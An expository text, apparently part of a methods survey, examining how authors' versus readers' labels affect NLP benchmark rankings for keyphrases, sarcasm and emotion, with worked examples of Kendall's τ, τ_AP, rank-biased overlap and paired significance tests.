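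In *Key Algorithms for Keyphrase Generation*, Glazkova, Morozov and Garipov (2024) asked three experts to assess keyphrase lists from the author and from three systems for each of 100 Russian abstracts in mathematics and computer science. The authors' lists had the fewest spelling mistakes, redundant phrases and generic words such as "study". But the experts found that the authors' lists failed to describe the content more often than the lists from two of the systems did.

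RuTermExtract, one of those two, is a program that picks out technical terms. Authors in this dataset gave about four keyphrases per text, and RuTermExtract matched them best when it returned ten, so its longer lists may explain much of its better coverage. More than half of the authors' keyphrases do not appear in the abstracts, and some may describe parts of the paper that an abstract leaves out. The experts also often disagreed with one another, especially about redundancy.

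The finding fits Turney's view that authors list only some of the good phrases, and it suggests that these omissions can affect a ranking. The model mBART matched authors' keyphrases better than RuTermExtract did, with an F1 of 0.17 against 0.11. But experts rated RuTermExtract's keyphrases above the authors' on coverage and did not rate mBART's above the authors', which implies the opposite order. Experts who cared more about redundancy would still prefer mBART, because RuTermExtract's lists were the most repetitive.

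Boudin and Aizawa conclude that the right keyphrases depend on the task. Phrases that help a search engine index a document may differ from phrases that help someone understand it, so each task may need its own gold standard. On this view, Glazkova and colleagues' experts showed only that authors' lists are poor summaries of an abstract, and the authors may not have been trying to summarize it.

### Intended and perceived sarcasm

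An expert can reasonably tell an author that a keyphrase is missing, but it is much harder to overrule an author about whether a remark was meant sarcastically.

*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. Users also had to explain the sarcasm and rewrite that tweet without it. One user's sarcastic tweet thanked a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing. The user explained that the writer had berated them at the event, which readers could not have known from the tweet.

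Users submitted 1,236 sarcastic tweets, but the dataset contains 777. The researchers removed some in quality checks, and a trained linguist rejected others because the user's explanation was unclear or unconvincing. The dataset kept all but one of the 3,708 non-sarcastic tweets. A tweet therefore counts as sarcastic only if its author said so and another person accepted the explanation.

Oprea and Magdy then had three crowd workers label each tweet in a test set and took the majority label. The table compares the majority labels with the tweet authors' own labels.

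| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the tweets that authors meant sarcastically (26 of 87), and 45% of the tweets that readers took to be sarcastic were not meant that way (50 of 111). Treating the readers as a system and scoring them against the authors' labels gives an F1 of 0.62. Oprea and Magdy conclude that third-party labels for sarcasm "should not be trusted".

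That conclusion is too strong for these figures. The table gives a κ of 0.51 between the authors and the readers' majority, while κ between pairs of readers was only 0.36 to 0.39. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so the comparison favours the authors, but it still gives no evidence that readers disagree with authors more than with one another. More readers per tweet might settle some of the 76 disagreements in the table, though additional readers would not have understood the tweet about the book signing either.

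Readers did worse on an older set of tweets, half of which researchers had collected because their authors had tagged them "#sarcasm" or "#sarcastic". Annotators who saw the tagged tweets without their tags labelled 58% of them as not sarcastic. Some of these may only have been about sarcasm, and in others the author may have added the tag because the sarcasm would not have been clear without it. None of the sarcastic tweets in iSarcasm has such a tag, so collecting tweets by tag and by survey seems to produce different kinds of sarcasm, even though both methods rely on authors.

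The choice between authors' and readers' labels can change a ranking because the two sets differ on 76 of 459 tweets, or 16.6%. On each of these tweets, a system's output matches either the author's label or the readers'. Suppose System A matches the author on 60% of them and System B on 50%. Replacing the authors' labels with the readers' then lowers System A's accuracy by 3.3 points and leaves System B's unchanged, so System A stays ahead of System B only if it led by more than 3.3 points. If one system always matched the authors on these tweets and the other always matched the readers, the difference between their accuracies would change by 33 points.

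Oprea and Magdy scored seven systems against the authors' labels but not against the readers', so their results cannot show whether any real systems would swap ranks under the readers' labels. The best system reached an F1 of 0.36, far below the readers' 0.62.

Oprea and Magdy also ran five of these systems on the older tweets with readers' labels, which gives the nearest available comparison. The two rankings have a τ of 0.4, and the system that came first on the older tweets came third on iSarcasm. This is weak evidence about annotators, because the tweets changed along with the labels. The five F1 scores on iSarcasm are also within 0.04 of each other, so chance could easily have changed their order.

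Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022) later used this approach in a larger contest, *SemEval-2022 Task 6*. Authors supplied and labelled the texts, in English and Arabic, and systems had to detect sarcasm and identify its type.

### Emotions that writers report and readers infer

Emotion benchmarks have the same problem, because most of them use readers' labels to represent what a writer felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States. Each writer marked which of 27 emotions their own posts expressed, or chose "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 also labelled the posts.

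Agreement with the authors was low, with κ ranging from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The table shows precision, recall and F1 against the authors' labels, averaged over emotions.

| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers with the author's background | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers with a different background | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

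A shared background helped readers only a little. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race also made almost no practical difference. The main obstacle seems to be that the posts contain too little information. Readers and models did well when a post included words like "happy" or "thank you", but badly on a post introducing a pet dove, which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Reddit replies were also difficult without the rest of the conversation.

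Some of the disagreement probably comes from the authors. Li and colleagues suspected that some authors had labelled their posts carelessly, and most of the suspect labels were on posts where agreement was low. The researchers kept these labels because nobody can check what an author felt. The posts could also be up to a year old, and the survey asked which emotions a post expressed, which differs slightly from asking what its author felt while writing it. The labels may therefore partly reflect how the authors read their own posts later.

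The models agreed with the authors' own labels more than human readers did. An ordinary emotion benchmark, which uses readers' labels as its gold standard, could not have shown this because it would have counted an error whenever a model recognised an emotion that the readers had missed. Li and colleagues did not score the five models against the readers' labels, so we don't know whether doing so would change their ranking.

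The gap also appears outside social media. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service conversations, compared participants' own emotion labels with those of three outside annotators and found that they differed.

### Matching the annotators to the use

For sarcasm and emotion, the right annotator group depends on whether a system should recover what the author meant or predict how readers will interpret the text. Oprea and Magdy give the example of opinion mining, which aims to find out what people think and so needs authors' labels. If someone writes "great service" after a terrible meal, the restaurant needs to know that the customer was unhappy. For hate speech detection, they consider it important to know how different audiences might interpret a post, which calls for readers' labels. Similarly, a chatbot that offers emotional support should recognise what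 the user feels, while a tool that warns people how an email might come across should predict the recipient's reaction.

Search has its own version of the author's advantage, since the person who typed a query knows best what they were looking for.

Keyphrases chosen by authors, indexers and readers suit different tools. Authors' lists suit a tool that suggests keywords to people submitting papers, because its users are authors. Indexers' terms suit a library catalogue, where consistent names help people find everything on a topic. Readers' labels suit a tool that highlights important phrases on the page, where it hardly matters that readers rarely choose phrases that don't appear in the text.

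For other uses of keyphrases, there is no obvious group of annotators to choose. *A Review of Keyphrase Extraction* mentions publishers that use keyphrases to find reviewers for submitted papers or to recommend articles. Neither an author's list nor a student's shows directly which phrases would lead to a good reviewer. Boudin and Aizawa suggest testing keyphrases by their results in such cases, for example by measuring how much they improve a search engine. This takes more computing time, so they also propose having language models judge keyphrases. But a language model may favour one annotator group's preferences, as Jha found on MultiPref.

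Another drawback of authors' labels is that they may already be public. The SemEval-2010 organisers did not base the official ranking on the authors' keyphrases alone, partly because contestants could have looked them up in the original papers. Language models may have the same advantage by accident. Boudin and Aizawa think it likely that the models' training data includes many of the documents in current benchmarks, and a paper's keyphrases are usually printed on its first page.

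## Rank correlation between two rankings of the same systems

Once authors and readers have each labelled the same items, a researcher can rank the systems by each gold standard. A rank correlation coefficient is a single number that measures how similar the two rankings are. The usual choice is Kendall's τ, which Maurice Kendall published in 1938. Spearman's ρ, from 1904, is also common.

### Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ

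Suppose one annotator group's labels rank five systems A, B, C, D, E, and another group's labels rank them B, A, C, E, D.

Kendall's τ compares the systems two at a time. Among n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If P of them are in the same order in both rankings and Q are in opposite orders, then

τ = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five systems make ten pairs. The two groups disagree on the order of two pairs, A and B, and D and E, and agree on the other eight, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

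Spearman's ρ depends on how far each system moves. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks, and no systems are tied, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

C keeps its place and the other four systems each move by one, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The same two rankings have a τ of 0.6 and a ρ of 0.8, so comparing one study's τ with another's ρ makes no sense.

Because ρ squares the differences in rank, one large difference lowers it more than several small ones. The orders C B A E D and B C D E A each reverse four pairs from A B C D E, so τ is 0.2 for both. But ρ is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second, in which A falls from first place to last.

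τ has a simpler interpretation. The share of pairs that swap is

(1 − τ)/2

so a τ of 0.6 means that 20% of the pairs are in opposite orders, and a τ of 0.9 means 5%. A τ of 0 means that half the pairs swap, which is what two unrelated rankings would give on average.

### Tied systems

Two systems sometimes have exactly the same score, especially on a small test. Suppose the second group's labels leave A and B tied for first place, followed by C, D and E. Nine pairs are in the same order in both rankings, and the tenth is in neither the same order nor the opposite one. Dividing by all ten pairs gives 0.9. Ferro (2017), in *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures*, uses a version called τ-b, which makes an allowance for ties:

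τ-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U))

T is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and U is the number tied only in the second. Here τ-b is 9/√(9 × 10) = 0.95.

Urbano and Marrero, in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, explain that the right formula for handling ties depends on whether one of the rankings is the true one. τ-b is meant for comparing two observers' rankings when the true ranking is unknown, so it suits a comparison of two annotator groups. With ties, (1 − τ)/2 only approximates the share of swapped pairs.

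### Giving more weight to the top

With five systems, τ is 0.8 whether only the top two swap or only the bottom two swap. Most readers of a leaderboard would care much more about a swap at the top. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, therefore proposed τ_AP, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. It is named after average precision, a search metric that does the same.

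τ_AP treats one ranking as the reference and goes down the other from second place. At place i, C(i) is the number of systems above that place that the reference also puts above the system there. Then

τ_AP = 2/(n − 1) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. When the top two systems swap, the system in second place has one system above it, and that one is wrong. The four shares C(i)/(i − 1) are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their mean is 0.75, so τ_AP is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.50. When the bottom two swap, only the system in fifth place has a wrong system above it, and the other three are right. The shares are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, and τ_AP is 0.875.

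Yilmaz and colleagues proved that τ_AP equals τ on average when the swaps are spread evenly over the ranking, and is lower when they concentrate near the top. Comparing the two therefore indicates roughly where the swaps are. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) ranked 59 search systems by human relevance labels and again by a language model's labels. τ was 0.92 but τ_AP was only 0.76, so the two sets of labels disagreed mostly about the order of the better systems.

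The value of τ_AP can depend on which ranking is the reference. If A falls from first place to last, τ_AP is 0.50 with the original order as the reference and −0.04 with the new one. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest averaging the two values when neither ranking is the true one, which gives 0.23 here. Authors and readers usually have no true ranking, so the average is the safer choice. If they used only one value, the best system's fall to last place could count as no worse than a swap of the top two.

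Rank-biased overlap takes another approach. Ferro describes it in terms of a person who reads down both rankings at once. At each depth, this person notes what share of the systems so far appear in both lists, and then continues with a fixed probability p or stops. Rank-biased overlap is the share that the person can expect to see on stopping:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d − 1) × (share in common among the top d)

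A smaller p puts more weight on the top places. Unlike τ, this measure also works for lists with different members, such as two top tens from a long leaderboard.

The table compares the coefficients for several ways a second group might reorder A B C D E. The first group's order is the reference for τ_AP, and p is 0.5.

| Second group's order | τ | ρ | τ_AP | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
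| B A C D E | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A B C E D | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.98 |
| B A C E D | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.48 |
| B C D E A | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| E D C B A | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.00 | 0.15 |

Rank-biased overlap runs from 0 to 1, but it can be misleadingly high on short leaderboards. Both lists contain the same five systems, so they overlap completely at depth five, whatever their order. With p = 0.9, even the fully reversed ranking would score 0.74.

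### How τ can mislead

When there are few systems, τ can easily be high by chance. Five systems have 120 possible orders, and 14 of them have a τ of at least 0.6 with any given order. Two unrelated rankings would therefore reach 0.6 about 12% of the time. With ten systems, the chance is under 1%.

With many systems, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant, so testing whether τ is above zero is of little use. Ferro cites work in which random relevance labels still produced a τ of 0.4 to 0.5. A τ of 0.5 between two gold standards could therefore be statistically significant and still be no higher than random labels can produce.

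Including very weak systems raises τ, because they rank at the bottom under almost any set of labels. Suppose five such systems join the five in the example, and both groups rank them last and in the same order. The same two pairs are swapped, but there are now 45 pairs in total, so τ rises from 0.6 to 0.91 even though the groups still disagree about which system is best.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) compares rankings of 75 search systems based on human labels and on a language model's labels. τ was 0.89 for all 75 systems but fell to 0.84 without the bottom 15. These values imply that the two rankings ordered roughly 150 pairs differently among all 75 systems and about 140 among the top 60. Including the bottom 15 raised τ because they added more than a thousand pairs but only about ten disagreements.

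Among the top 20 systems, τ was 0.51, so about 47 of the 190 pairs swapped order. These pairs are 7% of all pairs but account for almost a third of the swaps. Some of the swaps are probably noise, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge, because the human labels covered only 27 queries and the best systems had similar scores.

Search researchers often drop the bottom quarter of the systems before computing τ, partly in case some of them have bugs. Ferro tested whether this matters by scoring a large number of search systems with eight metrics and correlating the resulting rankings. Dropping the weak systems changed the values of τ but did not much affect which metrics appeared similar to one another. This suggests that dropping systems matters little when comparing many values of τ from the same set of systems, but it can affect whether a single τ looks high.

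τ also ignores the gaps between scores. Suppose three systems score 60, 59.9 and 40. If a new gold standard swaps the first two, τ is 0.33. If it swaps the last two instead, τ is also 0.33, although the labels must have changed far more to overcome a gap of nearly 20 points.

τ also doesn't account for whether the differences between systems are statistically significant. *When Rank Order Isn't Enough* (Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2018) proposes new coefficients meant to correct this. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels* (Otero, Parapar and Ferro, 2023) gives the example of three systems that have the same order under two sets of labels, but every difference between them is significant with the first set and none is with the second. τ is 1, yet a researcher with only the second set would have no good evidence that any of the systems is better than another.

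Kendall's τ can be high even when the winner changes. If the best of n systems falls to last place and the others keep their order, n − 1 pairs change order and τ is 1 − 4/n, which is 0.92 for 50 systems.

Less extreme cases occur in practice. Yilmaz and colleagues used data from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They ranked the systems by the full set of labels and then by a smaller set, which covered only the documents that one of the systems had found. τ between the two rankings was 0.95, even though the system that came first by the smaller set was seventh by the full set. τ_AP was lower, at 0.85.

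In another comparison, they kept only the labels for documents that at least one system had ranked in its top six. τ was 0.90 across all the systems and 0.91 among the ten worst, but only 0.16 among the ten best. Both comparisons used fewer labels from the same assessors, so the results concern τ itself and are not evidence about the effect of changing annotators.

### Where the 0.9 threshold came from

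Many search researchers treat two rankings as equivalent if τ is at least 0.9. Yilmaz and colleagues credit this threshold to Voorhees's *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents* (2001). Ferro credits earlier studies of agreement between assessors with both this threshold and a second one of 0.8, below which the rankings differ noticeably.

The 0.9 figure seems to come from experiments in which TREC changed its assessors. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide about these experiments, gives a mean τ of 0.938 between rankings based on different assessors' labels. Another NIST slide, *Compute Correlation among Rankings*, gives a mean of 0.963 between rankings based on gold standards that each used one judge's labels per document. If replacing one competent assessor with another typically lowers τ to about 0.94, a cheaper method that reaches 0.9 changes the ranking only slightly more.

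This argument is sensible for a study of cheaper labelling or a new metric, but circular for a study of annotator disagreement. The threshold assumes that the effect of changing assessors is acceptable, so it cannot be used to show that. A τ of 0.9 in an author-reader comparison shows only that the two rankings differ about as much as rankings by different TREC assessors do.

The threshold also depends on TREC's conditions, where dozens of systems vary widely in quality. With five systems and no ties, τ cannot be 0.9, because the highest possible value below 1 is 0.8. With 50 systems, a τ of 0.9 allows 61 swapped pairs, and all of them could be near the top. In *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, Sanderson and Soboroff (2007) warned that decisions based on such thresholds were less reliable than researchers had assumed. They noted that τ tends to be higher when the systems' scores cover a wide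 range, so the same labels could pass with one set of systems and fail with another.

The threshold is therefore a poor test of a benchmark. As with the group shifts on MultiPref, it is better to compare the τ between groups with the τ between two sets of readers from the same group. A between-group τ of 0.85 would suggest a real difference if the within-group τ were 0.97, but not if it were also 0.85.

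### A bootstrap interval for τ

τ depends on which items were sampled. The bootstrap, which Jha used to see how often MultiPref's ranking changes, can also estimate how much τ might vary. The researcher randomly draws as many items as the benchmark contains, allowing repeats, averages each system's scores on them under each gold standard, and computes τ between the two resulting rankings. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the τ values form an interval.

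Each draw must use the same items for both gold standards. If two groups of annotators had given identical labels, τ would then be 1 in every draw. If the items were drawn separately for each gold standard, τ could be lower despite the identical labels, because one sample might happen to contain more items that suited one of two close systems and so reverse their order.

When a benchmark has several items that belong together, such as comparisons of different answers to one prompt, the researcher should draw prompts and keep all of each prompt's comparisons. Treating the comparisons as unrelated would usually make the interval too narrow.

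The bootstrap can only reuse the items in the sample. The earlier example, in which two annotators ranked Systems A and B in opposite orders, had only three papers, which allow 27 equally likely draws. The two rankings are opposite in 25 of these draws, and one annotator's scores are tied in the other two. Three papers are far too few to show how the systems would do on a fourth, even though the bootstrap result looks almost certain.

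Urbano and Marrero, in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*, tested resampling on a related problem, estimating how well a ranking based on a limited number of queries would match the ranking an unlimited number would give, with the same kind of labels throughout. For each pair of systems, they resampled the queries 1,000 times and used the share of resamples in which the pair swapped places as the probability that its original order was wrong. The expected τ is 1 minus twice the average of these probabilities.

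They simulated 30,000 test collections in which they knew the true ranking. Their estimates of τ were off by about 0.065 on average with ten queries and 0.035 with fifty. The estimates tended to be too high, especially with few queries, and resampling overestimated τ more than the other three methods they proposed.

A bootstrap can also show whether one τ is reliably higher than another. Agichtein and colleagues compared relevance labels from a language model with labels from short programs written by another language model. For the 2020 TREC queries, τ with the human ranking was 0.95 for the model and 0.90 for the programs, and the bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero. For the 2021 queries, the values were 0.90 and 0.87, and the interval included zero.

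A confidence interval for τ computed by resampling items reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of items. If one annotator labelled everything, a second annotator's labels could produce a τ well outside the interval. Estimating the uncertainty from the choice of annotators requires several annotators per group, so that the researcher can resample them too. The interval also applies only to the systems already on the leaderboard. New systems might have scores closer together or be more sensitive to the choice of annotators.

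### Correlation across systems and across items

The system-level correlations so far show whether the systems keep their order. A researcher can instead correlate one system's scores on individual items under the two gold standards to see whether it does well on the same items according to both groups of annotators.

The two correlations can differ completely. In this invented example, three annotator groups each label the same three items, and the table lists each system's scores on items 1, 2 and 3, with the mean in brackets.

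| System | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 (0.7) | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 (0.7) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 (0.4) |
| B | 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 (0.5) | 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 (0.5) | 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 (0.5) |
| C | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 (0.3) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 (0.3) | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 (0.6) |

Groups 1 and 2 rank the systems identically, so τ is 1. But every system does best on item 1 according to group 1 and on item 3 according to group 2, and the ordinary correlation across items is −0.5 for each system. Groups 1 and 3 agree on which item each system does best on, with a correlation of 1 across items, but they rank the systems in reverse order, so τ is −1.

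Adding the same amount to all of one system's scores does not affect its correlation across items. Changing the annotator group can shift scores in this way. Between groups 1 and 3, for example, System A loses 0.3 on every item and System C gains 0.3. Two systems can therefore swap ranks even when the correlation across items is high. If a new group's labels instead lower every system's score on one item by the same amount, the correlation across items may change, but the ranking will not.

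Some studies pool the scores of all systems on all items into one correlation, which mixes the two questions. In the example, this correlation is 0.36 for groups 1 and 2, which agree on the ranking, and 0.19 for groups 1 and 3, which rank the systems in opposite orders. These two numbers alone show little of how much the rankings differ.

Agreement on labels, unlike τ and ρ, does not involve the systems' scores, so *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) reported it separately when comparing 42 sets of automatic relevance labels with human ones. Many of the sets kept the systems in a similar order even though some gave higher relevance labels than others.

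Agichtein and colleagues found that two sets of labels can agree with human labels to a similar degree but rank systems very differently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance much as κ does. For the 2020 queries, two simple automatic methods had α values of 0.25 and 0.28 with the human labels. The τ between the systems' ranking by the automatic labels and the human ranking was 0.86 for the first method and only 0.30 for the second. A third method labelled passages by how well their words matched the query, and its τ was negative. It gave the most credit to passages that word-matching search systems tend to find, so its mistakes favoured those systems.

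## Paired significance tests across gold standards

Unlike Kendall's τ, significance tests estimate how easily chance could have produced a difference. A researcher assumes there is no real difference (the null hypothesis) and calculates p, the probability that chance alone would then produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a difference is significant if p is below 0.05.

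### Eight documents by hand

This invented example shows a keyphrase system's F1 scores (out of 100) on eight documents, first against the authors' labels and then against readers' labels. The last column ranks the differences between the two scores by size, ignoring sign.

| Document | Authors' labels | Readers' labels | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 32 | +12 | 4 |
| 2 | 35 | 55 | +20 | 6 |
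| 3 | 60 | 55 | −5 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 25 | +15 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 55 | +30 | 8 |
| 6 | 50 | 42 | −8 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 30 | +25 | 7 |
| 8 | 40 | 43 | +3 | 1 |
| Mean | 30.6 | 42.1 | +11.5 | |

An unpaired t-test, which treats the two columns of scores as unrelated samples, gives p = 0.17. Most of the noise comes from some documents being much harder than others. A paired test uses only the difference between each document's two scores, so whatever makes a document hard under both gold standards cancels out. Pairing helps here because the two columns have a correlation of 0.70.

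The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which keyphrase researchers have used to compare gold standards, is a paired test that uses only the signs of the differences and the ranks of their absolute values. The two negative differences, −5 and −8, have ranks 2 and 3, which add up to 5. The ranks of the six positive differences add up to 31. If the gold standard had no effect, each rank would be equally likely to carry a plus or a minus, so all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs would be equally likely. The negative ranks add up to 5 or less in ten of these patterns, and the positive ranks do in another ten. The exact two-sided p is therefore 20/256 = 0.078.

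The permutation test flips the signs in the same way but keeps the actual sizes of the differences. The two negative differences add up to 13 points. Eight of the 256 patterns have a negative total of 13 or less, and another eight have a positive total that small, so p = 16/256 = 0.063. With more documents there are too many patterns to list, so a computer draws a large random sample.

The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error:

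t = 11.5 / (13.8/√8) = 2.36

where 13.8 is the standard deviation of the eight differences. For eight documents this gives p = 0.051. None of the three paired tests is significant, though the t-test comes very close.

### Assumptions of the three tests

The t-test assumes that the mean difference is normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples even when the individual differences are far from normal. The permutation test does not require normality, but it assumes that, under the null hypothesis, each document's two scores could equally well have been swapped. The Wilcoxon test assumes that the differences are symmetric around their centre, which can cause problems on benchmarks.

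Suppose the differences between two systems' scores on eight documents are +1, +2, +3, +4, +5, +6, +7 and −28. Their mean is zero, so a benchmark that averages scores would show a tie. The Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.20 because it counts the 28-point loss only as rank 8. If the same pattern repeats over 80 documents, the mean is still zero, but the Wilcoxon p drops to about 0.00003.

Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, compared significance tests on simulated search scores. They generated pairs of systems with equal true means, so every significant result was an error. With 50 queries and a threshold of 0.05, the t-test and the permutation test made errors 5% of the time, as they should. The Wilcoxon test made errors more often, and became less reliable as the number of queries grew. It was sometimes slightly better at detecting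 real differences, but not by enough to make up for the extra errors. Urbano and colleagues recommend the t-test for comparing mean scores, which most rankings are based on.

### Three questions about two gold standards

Researchers can use any of these tests to answer three questions about systems A and B and gold standards g and h. Each question requires computing a different number for each item, but the test is otherwise the same.

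| Test | Number computed for each item | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shift test | A(h) − A(g) | Does one system's score level change with the gold standard? |
| Lead test | A(g) − B(g) | Does A beat B under one gold standard? |
| Change-of-lead test | [A(h) − B(h)] − [A(g) − B(g)] | Does A's lead over B change with the gold standard? |

The example with eight documents was a shift test. Only the change-of-lead test directly concerns a swap, because its numbers average d_A − d_B, the difference in group shifts that must exceed the old lead for a swap to happen.

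Suppose a new gold standard adds exactly 5 points out of 100 to every system's score on every document. With eight documents, the Wilcoxon shift test gives p = 2/256 = 0.008 for each system, because all eight differences are positive. Every shift is significant, but the systems' leads over one another and their ranking stay the same.

The opposite can also happen. In the next example, the new labels make some documents easier for both systems and others harder. They also slightly improve System B's score relative to System A's.

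| | Doc. 1 | Doc. 2 | Doc. 3 | Doc. 4 | Doc. 5 | Doc. 6 | Doc. 7 | Doc. 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of A | +17 | −23 | +12 | −18 | +7 | −13 | +2 | −8 | −3 |
| Shift of B | +23 | −17 | +18 | −12 | +13 | −7 | +8 | −2 | +3 |
| Change in A's lead | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

Switching gold standards changes System A's score by an average of 12.5 points per document, but the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. The Wilcoxon shift test gives p = 0.55 for each system. But if A led by 3 points under the first gold standard, B leads by 3 under the second. The change-of-lead test gives p = 0.008 because subtracting one system's shift from the other's removes the effects they share.

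A significant change in the lead does not prove a swap, since the lead may only have grown or shrunk. Medical statisticians make the same distinction when a treatment works differently in two groups of patients. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* calls it a quantitative interaction if the treatment helps both groups but helps one more, and a qualitative interaction if it helps one group and is useless or harmful in the other. A swap is like a qualitative interaction in which the better treatment for one group is the worse one for the other. The clearest evidence for a swap is a significant lead for A on one gold standard and a significant lead for B on the other. Close systems will rarely produce both results, and *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* likewise describes the usual tests for qualitative interactions as not very powerful.

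### Significant under one gold standard only

Suppose A's lead is significant with the experts' labels (p = 0.005) but not with the crowd workers' (p = 0.2). These results alone don't show that the two groups disagree about A and B. Garofalo, Giovagnoli and colleagues (2022) warn in *Interaction effect* against the same inference in neuroscience, where researchers find an effect in one group but not in another and report a difference between the groups without testing for one.

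*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a statistics blog post, compares leads of 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors to show that a difference in significance is weak evidence of a real difference. The leads differ by about 1.5 standard errors. If they come from two separate experiments of the same size, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each lead, so the difference has a p-value of 0.28.

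The two gold standards cover the same items, though, so their results are not independent. If A's lead tends to be large on the same items under both, much of the noise cancels out when one lead is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of leads, the same two p-values would imply a p of 0.016 for the change in lead. Researchers therefore can't tell from the two p-values alone whether the lead has changed, and have to test the change directly on the item scores.

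### What a non-significant result leaves open

A test on few items can miss large differences. With five documents, the smallest possible two-sided p for the Wilcoxon or permutation test is 2/32 = 0.0625, so neither result can be significant at the 0.05 level, even if a system's score rises by 50 points on all five.

A non-significant result also doesn't show that two sets of scores have the same distribution. For example, a system might score 30 on every document under one gold standard, while under another it scores 0 on half the documents and 60 on the other half. The differences cancel out exactly, so all three paired tests give p = 1 even though the distributions are very different.

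The mistake is common. *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026), which describes a retrieval method for language-model agents, compared a language model's judgements of answers with human judgements in 15 cases. It used McNemar's test, a paired test for yes-or-no labels that counts only the items on which the two judges disagree. Fourteen of the 15 tests were not significant, and the paper took such results to show that the two kinds of judgement were "statistically equivalent". But the judges agreed on about 95% of items on average. At that rate, 100 items would include only about five disagreements, too few for a significant result even if all five went in the same direction. The language model's scores were also 2 to 3 points lower than the human scores on average, which hints at a small systematic difference that the separate tests were too weak to detect.

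Equivalence testing is a better way to show that a difference is negligible. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain the usual method in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. The researcher first sets upper and lower limits based on how large a difference would matter, then tests whether the true difference is below the upper limit and, separately, whether it is above the lower one. Both tests are significant at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies within the limits. For the eight documents at the start of this section, the t-test's 90% interval runs from about 2 to 21 points. This extends beyond limits of ±5 points, so equivalence testing does not show that the shift is negligible, even though its p-value was above 0.05.

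The natural limit for a change of lead is the size of A's old lead. That lead is itself an estimate, so it is safer to also check that A's lead is significant under both gold standards.

### Counting the pairs that stay significant

With many systems, researchers can test every pair for a significant difference under each gold standard and compare the results pair by pair. The total number of significant pairs under each standard is not enough to show how well the results agree. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) reports that 72% of pairs of search systems differed significantly in mean average precision with human labels, and 65% with labels from GPT-3.5. The pairs that were significant under both could make up anywhere from 37% to 65% of all pairs, and in some of them the system that scored higher with human labels could have scored lower with GPT-3.5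 labels.

Otero and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs by both significance and direction. They compared full sets of relevance labels from TREC with much smaller sets. The table gives their counts for the simplest way of choosing which documents to keep, with average precision as the metric.

| Outcome for a pair of systems | TREC-8, 100 labels per query | Deep Learning 2021, 10 labels per query |
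|---|---|---|
| Significant under both, same direction | 858 | 186 |
| Significant under one only, same order | 170 | 413 |
| Significant under one only, opposite order | 0 | 48 |
| Significant under both, opposite directions | 0 | 0 |
| Significant under neither | 1,457 | 1,498 |
| τ | 0.91 | 0.46 |

On TREC-8, a τ of 0.91 implies that about 112 of the 2,485 system pairs swapped order. None of these pairs differed significantly under either set of labels, so a researcher who relied only on significant results would not have noticed the swaps. The 2021 results are much worse. Of the 415 differences that were significant with the smaller set of labels, 229 (55%) were not significant with the full set, though again no pair was significant in opposite directions.

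The many pairs in the row "Significant under neither" should not count as agreement. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about replication studies, where researchers have treated two non-significant results as a success. A small enough sample will nearly always produce such a "success".

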